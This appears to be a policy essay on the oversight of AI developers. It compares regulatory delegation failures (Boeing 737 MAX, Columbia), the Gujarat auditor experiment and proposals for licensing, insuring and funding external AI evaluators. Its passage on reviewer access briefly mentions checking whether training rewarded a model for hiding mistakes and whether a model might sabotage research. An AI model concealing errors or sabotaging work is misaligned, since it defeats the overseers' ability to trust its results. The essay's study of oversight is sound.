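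To prevent such a deal, the regulator has to make reporting a finding worth at least as much to the reviewer as hiding it. Suppose a finding would cost a developer $10 million, and the developer can offer the reviewer favours, such as a future job, worth up to $2 million to him. The regulator would have to make reporting it worth $2 million to the reviewer. No agency pays its engineers that much, so the regulator would instead have to reduce what the developer stands to lose, or make a deal harder to arrange, perhaps by sending a second reviewer whom the developer would also have to win over.

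In an earlier version, Tirole (1985) concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) modelled the loss of effort directly by letting the agent pay the supervisor to stop looking. It found that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Testing an AI system thoroughly is expensive, so an AI regulator probably cannot ignore it. For example, a reviewer could skip testing long conversations and would then have no findings from them to hide.

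Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, reached a more hopeful result for the case where a supervisor monitors the agent's effort. In that case, the possibility of collusion does not leave the principal worse off if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning evidence that nobody can forge. The log of a failed test comes close to this, but an engineer's suspicion about long conversations does not. Regulators should therefore ask for logs where they exist, though many of the most useful warnings will still be matters of judgement.

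*Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) proposes another remedy, letting the middle layers of a bureaucracy make more decisions instead of mainly passing information upwards. The argument is about productivity, and a safety regulator should be wary of it. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, both Boeing's delegates and the regulator's managers had wide discretion.

### How Boeing's staff came to certify the 737 MAX

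The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, often manufacturers' employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorises companies instead, under which Boeing chose and managed its own representatives.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how delegation worked for the latest version of a 50-year-old aircraft design in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence on delegation comes from two official reviews, one by an international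 panel of aviation authorities and one by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. According to the international panel, the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The FAA intended to delegate low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

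The delegated work included safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

### What the FAA did not hear

Boeing's representatives knew about several problems that the FAA did not. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, whereas FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". At least four representatives knew of the test, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative asked about repeated MCAS activation and false sensor readings. Colleagues played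 down both concerns, and the FAA never heard of them. In 2017, a representative agreed to wait three years to repair an alert that did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. The alert should have warned pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed.

In 2013, another representative had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside Boeing as an addition to an existing system. Minutes of the meeting recorded a concern that calling MCAS new might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing's lawyer replied that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The House Committee pointed out that the same record limited the name to internal use.

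The representative who asked about false sensor readings had identified a central cause of both crashes two years before the first one, so competence and access were not the main problem here. The question went to colleagues who explained it away, and no rule required the representative to tell the FAA. Some of the others who stayed silent broke no rule either.

Boeing's procedures made such silence more likely. Managers and advisers were intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA, partly to limit inquiries to the agency's experts. The international panel found that representatives could contact the FAA office only with technical questions about its documented methods for showing compliance. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Tirole's model fits this case even without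 a bribe, because Boeing paid the representatives' salaries.

Information also got lost inside the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign. FAA test pilots knew because they took part in flights affected by the change, but the training group and the office overseeing Boeing learned of it only after the first crash. Williamson's layers do not capture this failure, because the information had to travel sideways between offices.

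### How managers treated the FAA's own engineers

The FAA's own experts faced a different problem, because their managers sometimes heard their objections and overruled them. The House Committee described three cases, two of which concern another Boeing aircraft, the 787:

- **Batteries.** An FAA engineer proposed a steel container for the 787's lithium batteries. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who did without one. After two battery incidents with fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel container.
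- **Rudder cable.** Fragments from a broken engine could cut the cable that moves the 737 MAX's rudder. At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse the method by which managers proposed to let Boeing comply. An expert panel and a review board both agreed with the specialists, but the responsible manager closed the matter in Boeing's favour. In all, 18 FAA officials had recommended otherwise.
- **Lightning.** In February 2019 the FAA office overseeing Boeing refused to let the company remove copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing appealed, and management reversed the decision a week later.

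Managers need the power to overrule experts, who can be wrong or too cautious. The outcome clearly vindicated the engineer only in the battery case. The rudder case is troubling mainly because, as the House Committee argued, management gave so many of its own specialists no substantive rebuttal.

These cases also suggest that the 737 MAX might have been unsafe even if the representatives had spoken up. The FAA would have been more likely to catch the danger, but its managers might still have accepted Boeing's answer. In a survey of the agency's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 69% of respondents felt comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% believed nobody would address them. Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the true proportions could be quite different.

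### Delegation after the crashes

The international panel recommended that the FAA involve itself more directly in safety-critical work and that representatives be able to speak freely with the agency's engineers. The panel did not call for an end to delegation. In December 2020, Congress took a similar approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer chooses as representatives, and the manufacturer may not interfere with their work or their communication with the agency. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, so they can no longer justify withholding it by saying that no rule required disclosure.

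These changes did not make the representatives independent of their employer. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the order in which Boeing would furlough people.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back from Boeing the task of issuing certificates that confirm a finished aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. On 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the FAA saw "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own, so it returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). In May 2025, it had already renewed Boeing's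 wider authority for three years.

Alternating weeks is a good way to test delegates. If Boeing's representatives were overlooking defects that FAA inspectors would catch, their weeks should produce fewer findings. However, the announcement contains no figures, and the representatives knew that the FAA was comparing them. The test also covered only part of their work. Airways, a trade publication, pointed out that the change concerns individual aircraft and does not mean that Boeing is certifying the designs again. Checking whether an aircraft matches its approved design is easier than deciding whether a new system like MCAS is safe. An AI regulator that copied the method would probably learn more about how delegates check test logs than about how they judge an unfamiliar danger.

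### Columbia and the briefing slides

Commercial pressure could explain much of what happened at Boeing, but the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* shows that warnings can weaken without it. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing. Engineers assessed the damage while the crew was in orbit, and mission managers concluded that there was no threat to safety. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

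The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported later that year, examined the slides the engineers had used to present their analysis. One had a title suggesting that test data showed "conservatism", which a manager would naturally take to mean a margin of safety. The foam that hit the wing was about 640 times larger than the pieces tested, with a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3. The slide gave these volumes near the bottom, in the smallest type. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. It criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers, and observed that explanations and supporting information are lost as an analysis moves up a hierarchy.

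The slides were only part of the failure. Managers did not obtain the images of the wing in orbit that engineers had asked for, so even a perfect summary would have left the damage uncertain. The board also found that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating "we found no evidence of danger" as good news without asking how closely the tests resembled the danger.

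### Getting doubts to the person who decides

One remedy is to give the expert a more direct line to the official. In the four-layer example, a warning has a 41% chance of reaching the official by the normal route. If the expert also sends it through a single intermediary who passes on 80% of warnings, independently of the four layers, the chance that at least one copy arrives rises to 88%.

Officials who hear every doubt through a direct line will soon stop listening, which is partly why the FAA accepted its buffer at Boeing. Reserving the line for serious cases might work better. For example, any expert who would vote against approval could have half an hour with the official before the decision. The EU's AI Act gives outsiders a similar channel by letting a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. Staff can also raise doubts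 in conversations outside the reporting line, but a regulator should not depend on those alone.

Another remedy is written dissent. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that did not make the original decision reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides based on the panel's report, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should not operate until its owner showed it could withstand newly assessed earthquake risks. The agency rejected his view in 2014, but had to answer his argument in writing, and it published the file.

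A procedure like this helps most when a supervisor would otherwise drop the objection. It helps less when the decision-maker has heard the objection and disagrees, as in the FAA's rudder case, where the specialists had a formal review and won it. The rule should therefore require anyone who overrules a dissent to give technical reasons, and it should send the dissent and the reasons to someone more senior. The procedure also depends on people's willingness to put their names to a dissent, so Boeing's representatives would have needed protection from the company as well as a way to file one.

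Officials can also read some of the raw reports and compare them with the summaries. Suppose the summaries omit a serious doubt in 30% of cases. An official who compares ten at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one omission, and will then know that the summaries are unreliable. Sampling is much worse at catching a single suppressed warning. If the warning appears in only one of 100 reports, an official who reads ten has a 10% chance of finding it.

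The official should pick the reports without telling managers in advance and have a technical adviser from outside the reporting line explain them. Even a raw report may be incomplete if the developer demanded redactions before the regulator's staff saw the evidence. Engineers may also write more guardedly once they know the official might read their notes, so it would help to ask each of them, at the top of every report, what they would most want to check if they had another month.

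## Who appoints and pays external experts

External experts do not work for the regulator, so the regulator cannot give them orders or promote them. It can still influence a review if it chooses the reviewer, controls the reviewer's pay, receives the report directly, or can remove a reviewer who does poor work. A developer that holds all four powers can hire a team it expects to be lenient, keep an unfavourable report to itself and hire someone else next year. Reviewers who know this will take care not to upset the developer, so it may never need to do these things.

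AI developers currently hold most of these powers. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Other arrangements, some in force and some only proposed, divide the powers differently:

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who can remove the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | Presumably the Commission | Commission | Commission |
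| California's SB 813 (voluntary) | Client, from auditors the state has approved | Usually the developer | Client | Client; the state can withdraw its approval |
| California's AB 1405 | Client, from a state registry | Usually the audited company | Audited company | Client; the state can strike the auditor off |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer | Federal overseers | Developer, presumably; the licensing body |
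| UK skilled-person review | Regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | Firm | Regulator | Whichever of them signed the contract |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic and the public | Anthropic, presumably |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled rule | Anthropic, presumably |

Where both the client and the state can get rid of a reviewer, the client can do so much more easily. A client can let a contract lapse without giving a reason. California can strike an auditor off its registry only for a violation of the law, and only after giving written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Reviewers will therefore usually have more to fear from a disappointed client than from the state.

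### Experts whom the European Commission appoints

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the law, or when the office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, alongside the Commission's own powers to inspect a model.

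Under this arrangement the Commission holds all four powers. The article does not require the developer to pay a fee, so the money presumably comes from the EU budget. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one under review. This protects against evaluators who go easy on one company in the hope of work from another. But it also rules out many of the people who know these systems best, since developers employ them or buy their services. The Commission may therefore find too few independent reviewers who can do the work.

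The Commission also chooses the scientific panel of up to 60 experts that can send the AI Office qualified alerts. The office may respond to an alert by opening an evaluation. The panel is unusual among the arrangements here because a developer cannot prevent an alert by declining to hire anyone. Panel members have no access of their own to the developer's systems, but they can ask the Commission to request information for them. The Commission can refuse such a request, and it can also choose not to act on an alert.

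### California's registered and approved auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to have an audit. AB 1405 creates a public registry and, from January 2029, bans unregistered auditors from conducting "covered" audits, which examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Much of the testing that METR or SecureBio does may fall outside that definition. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which are auditors the state has approved as experts in assessing AI risk. According to Mondaq, an executive order later in September brought the main deadlines forward, so the criteria for IVOs are due by 1 May 2027 and the registry should open the same year.

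Both laws allow the company under review to pay the reviewer. The text of SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" but forbids any payment that depends on the result. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a pass, but the prospect of next year's contract could still influence the reviewer, even if neither side mentions it, and that contract is worth more than most bonuses.

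AB 1405 has stricter rules on other conflicts. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not audit their own earlier work, take on a company if another business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not. An auditor who hopes to join a developer can therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends. In Tirole's model, a future job is one of the favours that can be given in exchange for silence.

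The biggest gap for a regulator is probably that AB 1405 does not routinely send it the audit report. The auditor must give the report to the audited company, including the audit's limitations and any material gaps in access, which a regulator would badly want to know. IVOs report to the state every year on their methods, governance and funding, but need not mention what they found at any particular developer.

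A developer might still volunteer for an audit, because under SB 813 an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the original bill offered much more protection. Courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Developers would then have been paying reviewers for legal protection, which a lenient reviewer could have provided as well as a strict one.

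BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for an IVO. The law does leave most of these to the state agency. This seems defensible because evaluators themselves admit that their field has not agreed on what counts as competence, but the value of the approval will depend on criteria that do not yet exist.

California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations, made with advice from four outside experts, that would require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature agrees, the choice of reviewer will matter more than it does now. Developers that volunteer for a review usually want to be believed,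 so they have some reason to pick a reviewer known for rigour, but developers that must pass a review to operate have more reason to pick a lenient one.

### Washington and other states

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the transparency law that California passed in 2025. Both require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but neither requires them to hire any, so developers keep all four powers.

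Connecticut has gone further with a pilot scheme, described in LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. That would close the gap in California's laws over who receives the report, but developers would still typically select and pay the reviewer.

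The only federal arrangement so far is a voluntary accord that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because nobody can enforce the accord, a company that replaced a demanding auditor with a more lenient one would risk embarrassment at most.

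### Reviews that the firm pays for and the regulator controls

British financial regulators have long used expert reviews that they largely control but mostly don't pay for. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. The firm may propose a reviewer, but the regulator must approve the choice, and since 2013 the regulator has also been able to appoint one directly and charge the firm. If the firm hires the reviewer, their contract must allow the reviewer to speak to the regulator and must waive any confidentiality duties that would prevent this.

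An AI regulator could copy much of this. It would not need a large budget, and it could set the review's question itself instead of accepting the developer's. But the reviewer may still sell other services to the developer, or hope to, and the developer may help soften the report even if the regulator receives it directly.

For a 2008 report to regulators, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired the accounting firm PwC to examine whether the bank had made payments that broke American sanctions. PwC learned that the bank had told staff to leave information about sanctioned countries out of payment messages. It wrote in a draft that it would have approached the work differently had it known this at the start. After the bank objected, PwC replaced the passage with a statement that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data. New York's Department of Financial Services discovered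 the change years later. In 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million and, for two years, to stay out of some kinds of consulting for banks the department regulated. The bank had chosen PwC itself, which made the arrangement weaker than the British one, but the pressure to soften a draft could arise under either. A regulator can partly guard against it by asking for the drafts.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

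The best evidence on selection and payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Many auditors charged too little to cover careful measurement.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator's help, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly left about half of them under the old rules. For the others, they changed several things at once:

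- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool instead of letting the factory pay.
- They fixed the fee in advance, at a level that covered proper measurement and left a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, and the auditors knew about these back-checks.

In the second year they added a fifth change, and paid auditors more if their readings came closer to those of the back-checks.

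Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The independent readings put the true figure at 59%, so at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%, must have received a false pass. Only 41% of all factories complied, and at most 44% of those with clean reports did, so a clean report was almost no evidence of compliance. Auditors often reported values just below the legal limit, which suggests that they had started from the limit and worked backwards.

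Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the rest. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which were also the ones the regulator was most likely to punish. In most fields, it is hard to tell whether stricter reviews make anything safer or just produce longer reports. This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers measured the pollution itself as well as studying the reports.

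### Which changes made the difference

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and back-checks together. Pay for accuracy began a year later, but comparing the two years gives only weak evidence of its effect, because auditors were also gaining experience with the new system and the researchers did not randomly choose who got the extra pay.

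A regulator should therefore be careful about copying only the cheapest part. If it set up a central fund but did no back-checks, auditors would no longer need to please the factory, but they could invent a plausible number and still collect the fee. If it did back-checks but left factories to choose and pay, auditors would risk being caught if they lied, but an honest report could still lose them the client. One of these changes alone might have been enough in Gujarat, but this experiment can't show whether it would have been.

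Random assignment would also be harder to apply to AI, because it works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. If only three organisations can review a frontier developer, a lottery will pick last year's reviewer a third of the time, and the developer can try to win favour with all three in advance by giving them consulting work. Reviewers also differ in expertise, so a lottery could assign biologists to examine computer security.

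Another difference is that an engineer can return to a chimney and measure its smoke again. An AI regulator could have someone repeat a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but no repeat test could check a judgement that a model is unlikely to sabotage research next year. Paying reviewers for accuracy would make sense only for claims that someone can check, and it might do harm if it led reviewers to neglect the rest.

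It is also unclear how much room AI reviews have to improve. Gujarat's auditors were passing nearly everyone, but there is no comparable measurement for AI reviewers, whose reputations may restrain them more. The effect on emissions depended on a regulator that could punish heavy polluters. If an AI regulator had no such power, reports might become more truthful while safeguards stayed as weak as before.

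Paying reviewers from a central fund seems to transfer best to AI, since reviewers want to keep a paying client whether it makes dye or language models. If there are too few reviewers for a lottery, the regulator can choose the team itself and could still use a lottery to decide which claims a second team will recheck.

### What repeat business does to a review

Familiarity with a company can make a reviewer lenient, as can being paid by it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, or when the team had less training or experience.

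The study is observational, so it cannot establish cause as firmly as the Gujarat experiment. A factory may have fewer violations on the second visit because it fixed those from the first. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from those that don't. But the study's result on payment agrees with Gujarat's, and it comes from many countries and a different kind of audit.

The obvious remedy is to change reviewers often, but new reviewers may be more likely to miss problems. In *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures*, Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan (2002) studied companies that went bankrupt and found that financial auditors had failed to warn of the danger more often in the early years of their relationship with the company. Newcomers presumably don't know where to look. This problem could be serious in AI, because a review team may need months to learn how a developer's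 systems and records work. A regulator might do better to keep the same reviewing organisation and replace some of its reviewers each year, so that the team includes both people who know the company and people with no personal ties there.

Credit ratings isolate the effect of payment somewhat better. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival S&P charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher during those years, and the gap disappeared after S&P started charging issuers too. Issuers were still paying the agencies to rate mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry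 Commission. Payment was only one cause, since the agencies also used poor models of the housing market. An AI regulator could easily end up with reviewers who have a reason to pass a system and methods too weak to show when a pass was undeserved.

### Licensed private verifiers

The main proposal for AI would keep private reviewers and have the state license them. LawAI traces it to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who was one of the four experts behind California's November recommendations. Under her proposal for "regulatory markets", the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme, and Fathom, a nonprofit, turned it into model legislation. Fathom also sponsored SB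 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

The argument for the proposal is largely the same as Brundage and colleagues' argument for private auditing, plus the claim that competition should push verifiers to improve their methods. LawAI objects that if developers select and pay the verifiers, competition may have the opposite effect, because a developer can hire the least demanding verifier.

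A market with thousands of competitors provides evidence for this worry. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Testing stations with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles, and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. The state had licensed these stations, so a licence alone did not solve the problem.

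Hadfield's best reply is that the state can take away a verifier's licence, and the verifier would then lose all its clients instead of one. The strength of this threat depends on how likely the state is to catch a false pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier has five clients who each pay $20 million a year, and that failing a client carries a 50% chance of losing that client. Honestly failing a client then costs the verifier an expected $10 million a year. A false pass risks the whole $100 million, so honesty is more profitable if the state would catch the false pass and withdraw the licence more than 10% of the time. A verifier with only one client has $20 million to lose, so the chance would have to exceed 50%.

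Even a 10% chance requires the state to find out that a report was wrong, which is the task it delegated. The state must also be willing to act. When American prosecutors pursued the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they agreed to defer prosecution, and commentators widely attributed this in part to fear of leaving only three large audit firms. An AI regulator with four licensed verifiers would be similarly reluctant to lose one, and the verifiers would know this.

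The proposal might still work if the state used its licensing power earlier in the process, for example by assigning a verifier to each developer and setting the fee. Verifiers would still choose the technical methods. This would keep the advantages of private expertise but lose most of the competition for clients, though verifiers could still compete for licences.

### Insurers in place of hired reviewers

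LawAI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety has to pay for the resulting harm, while a hired reviewer who makes the same mistake usually keeps the fee. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to investigate carefully and charge careless developers more.

Relying on insurers is an attractive way to make someone care about being right, at least for harms of ordinary size, but it works much less well for the disasters that frontier AI regulation is mostly about. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the policy covers the first $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so it would not spend more than that on preventing the disaster. An insurer also pays only if a court would hold the developer liable, which can be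 hard to establish if, say, a terrorist combined an AI's advice with information from elsewhere.

Insurers also lack a record of past AI disasters to calculate premiums from. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. If insurers would rather leave the market than investigate, a legal duty to buy insurance may leave developers unable to operate or make the government their insurer.

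Supporters can answer that the state could require much larger cover and make developers share the cost of one another's disasters. American nuclear operators already share costs this way. If the damages from an accident exceed the first layer of insurance, every operator must contribute to a pool worth more than $10 billion, which gives them a reason to care about safety at each other's plants. An AI pool would have fewer members, and they compete much more fiercely. Still, an insurer's assessment could be a useful second opinion for a regulator, because the insurer would lose money on some of its errors. It would be most informative about frequent, moderate harms.

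### Pooled and government funding

A central fund is the proposal closest to what the Gujarat researchers tested. Every developer would pay a compulsory charge, perhaps in proportion to its revenue or computing power, and a public body would use the money to hire reviewers. No developer could then punish an unfavourable report by withholding a fee. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, already gets most of its money from a compulsory charge on public companies and brokers.

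If developers sit on the fund's board, they can cut the budget for all reviewers instead of dropping one, and they have a common interest in doing so. Direct government funding avoids this but exposes reviewers to politics. In June 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and changed its mission. A charge fixed in law is safer than an annual grant, although a legislature can repeal it.

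A fund also leaves open who selects the reviewer. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to certain securities, so that issuers would still pay but could no longer choose the agency. The final law replaced this with a study and a weaker instruction to regulators, and no such board was ever created. The proposal had evidence behind it and a financial crisis to motivate it, so a good argument may not be enough to get an AI fund adopted.

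Donations can also fund reviewers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, and was discussing work at Anthropic at its own expense. Under this arrangement, the developer can't threaten to withhold payment. But critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors can have interests too, and a regulator that relies on donor-funded reviewers needs the donors to keep giving.

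### What Anthropic said about paying Accenture

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would evaluate its models and test its safeguards from inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) noted that there was no settled system for funding such evaluation, and that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

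Accenture and Anthropic have ties beyond the fee. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had earlier announced that the two companies had also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design products based on Anthropic's models. A harsh report could therefore hurt sales of products that Accenture helps to design and sell.

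More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. They asked that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would probably fail the first condition, but it is less clear whether it would meet Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic listed its requirements for evaluators in October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they include holding no stake in the developer and not depending on it financially.

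Accenture's size is the best argument that it meets this standard. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, which the announcement does not state, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of revenue. A small nonprofit that received the same amount would depend on it.

But the people who write the report may depend on a client much more than their firm does. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, which was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was one of the most important clients for the Houston partners who handled the account, and Andersen approved financial statements that turned out to be badly misleading. A regulator would therefore want to know how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic, and whether the evaluators' bonuses depend on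 keeping the contract.

Anthropic can reasonably reply that neither a pooled fund nor a government programme exists yet, and that waiting for one would mean less scrutiny in the meantime. It disclosed that it was paying and acknowledged that this should change. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the partnership is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. These are good reasons to let the work begin, but they give a regulator less reason to rely on the result, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it and a temporary arrangement can last for years if nobody has to replace it.

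With METR paying for its own work at the same company, a regulator could ask METR and Accenture to examine the same few claims separately, then compare the results. If Accenture consistently found fewer problems, its commercial ties or weaker technical skills might explain the difference, and the regulator would need to check the working papers to tell which.

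## What external experts may see and publish

METR pays for its own work at Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot cut off its funding after an unfavourable report. But Anthropic still decides what METR's staff may examine and can keep some of their evidence from the public. A financially independent reviewer can therefore reach a wrong conclusion because the developer left something out, and the public may be unable to check even a correct one.

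### What access consists of

Developers often say that they give reviewers "deep access". A regulator should ask which of these things a reviewer can actually use:

- models, including *checkpoints*, which are versions that a developer saves at intervals during training;
- training records, such as the data, the rewards the model received and transcripts of its attempts at tasks;
- internal documents, such as source code and unredacted risk reports;
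- monitoring records, which show what the company's own systems flagged while staff used the model;
- time on site, with people who can explain the rest.

Someone who has only the finished model can measure how often it refuses dangerous requests, but can't find out whether training rewarded it for hiding its mistakes. Early outside testers sometimes lacked even the finished model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement about GPT-4 from when METR was still part of another nonprofit, ARC. It says that to judge the launched model reliably, ARC would have needed to test the final version and fine-tune it (train it further on ARC's own examples). OpenAI has since expanded access to its models, reporting in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and final launch candidates for its o3 model.

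A product can still change after the reviewers finish. Britain's AI Security Institute found a serious weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had fixed it before launch. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only the word of OpenAI and testers it had engaged that the fix worked.

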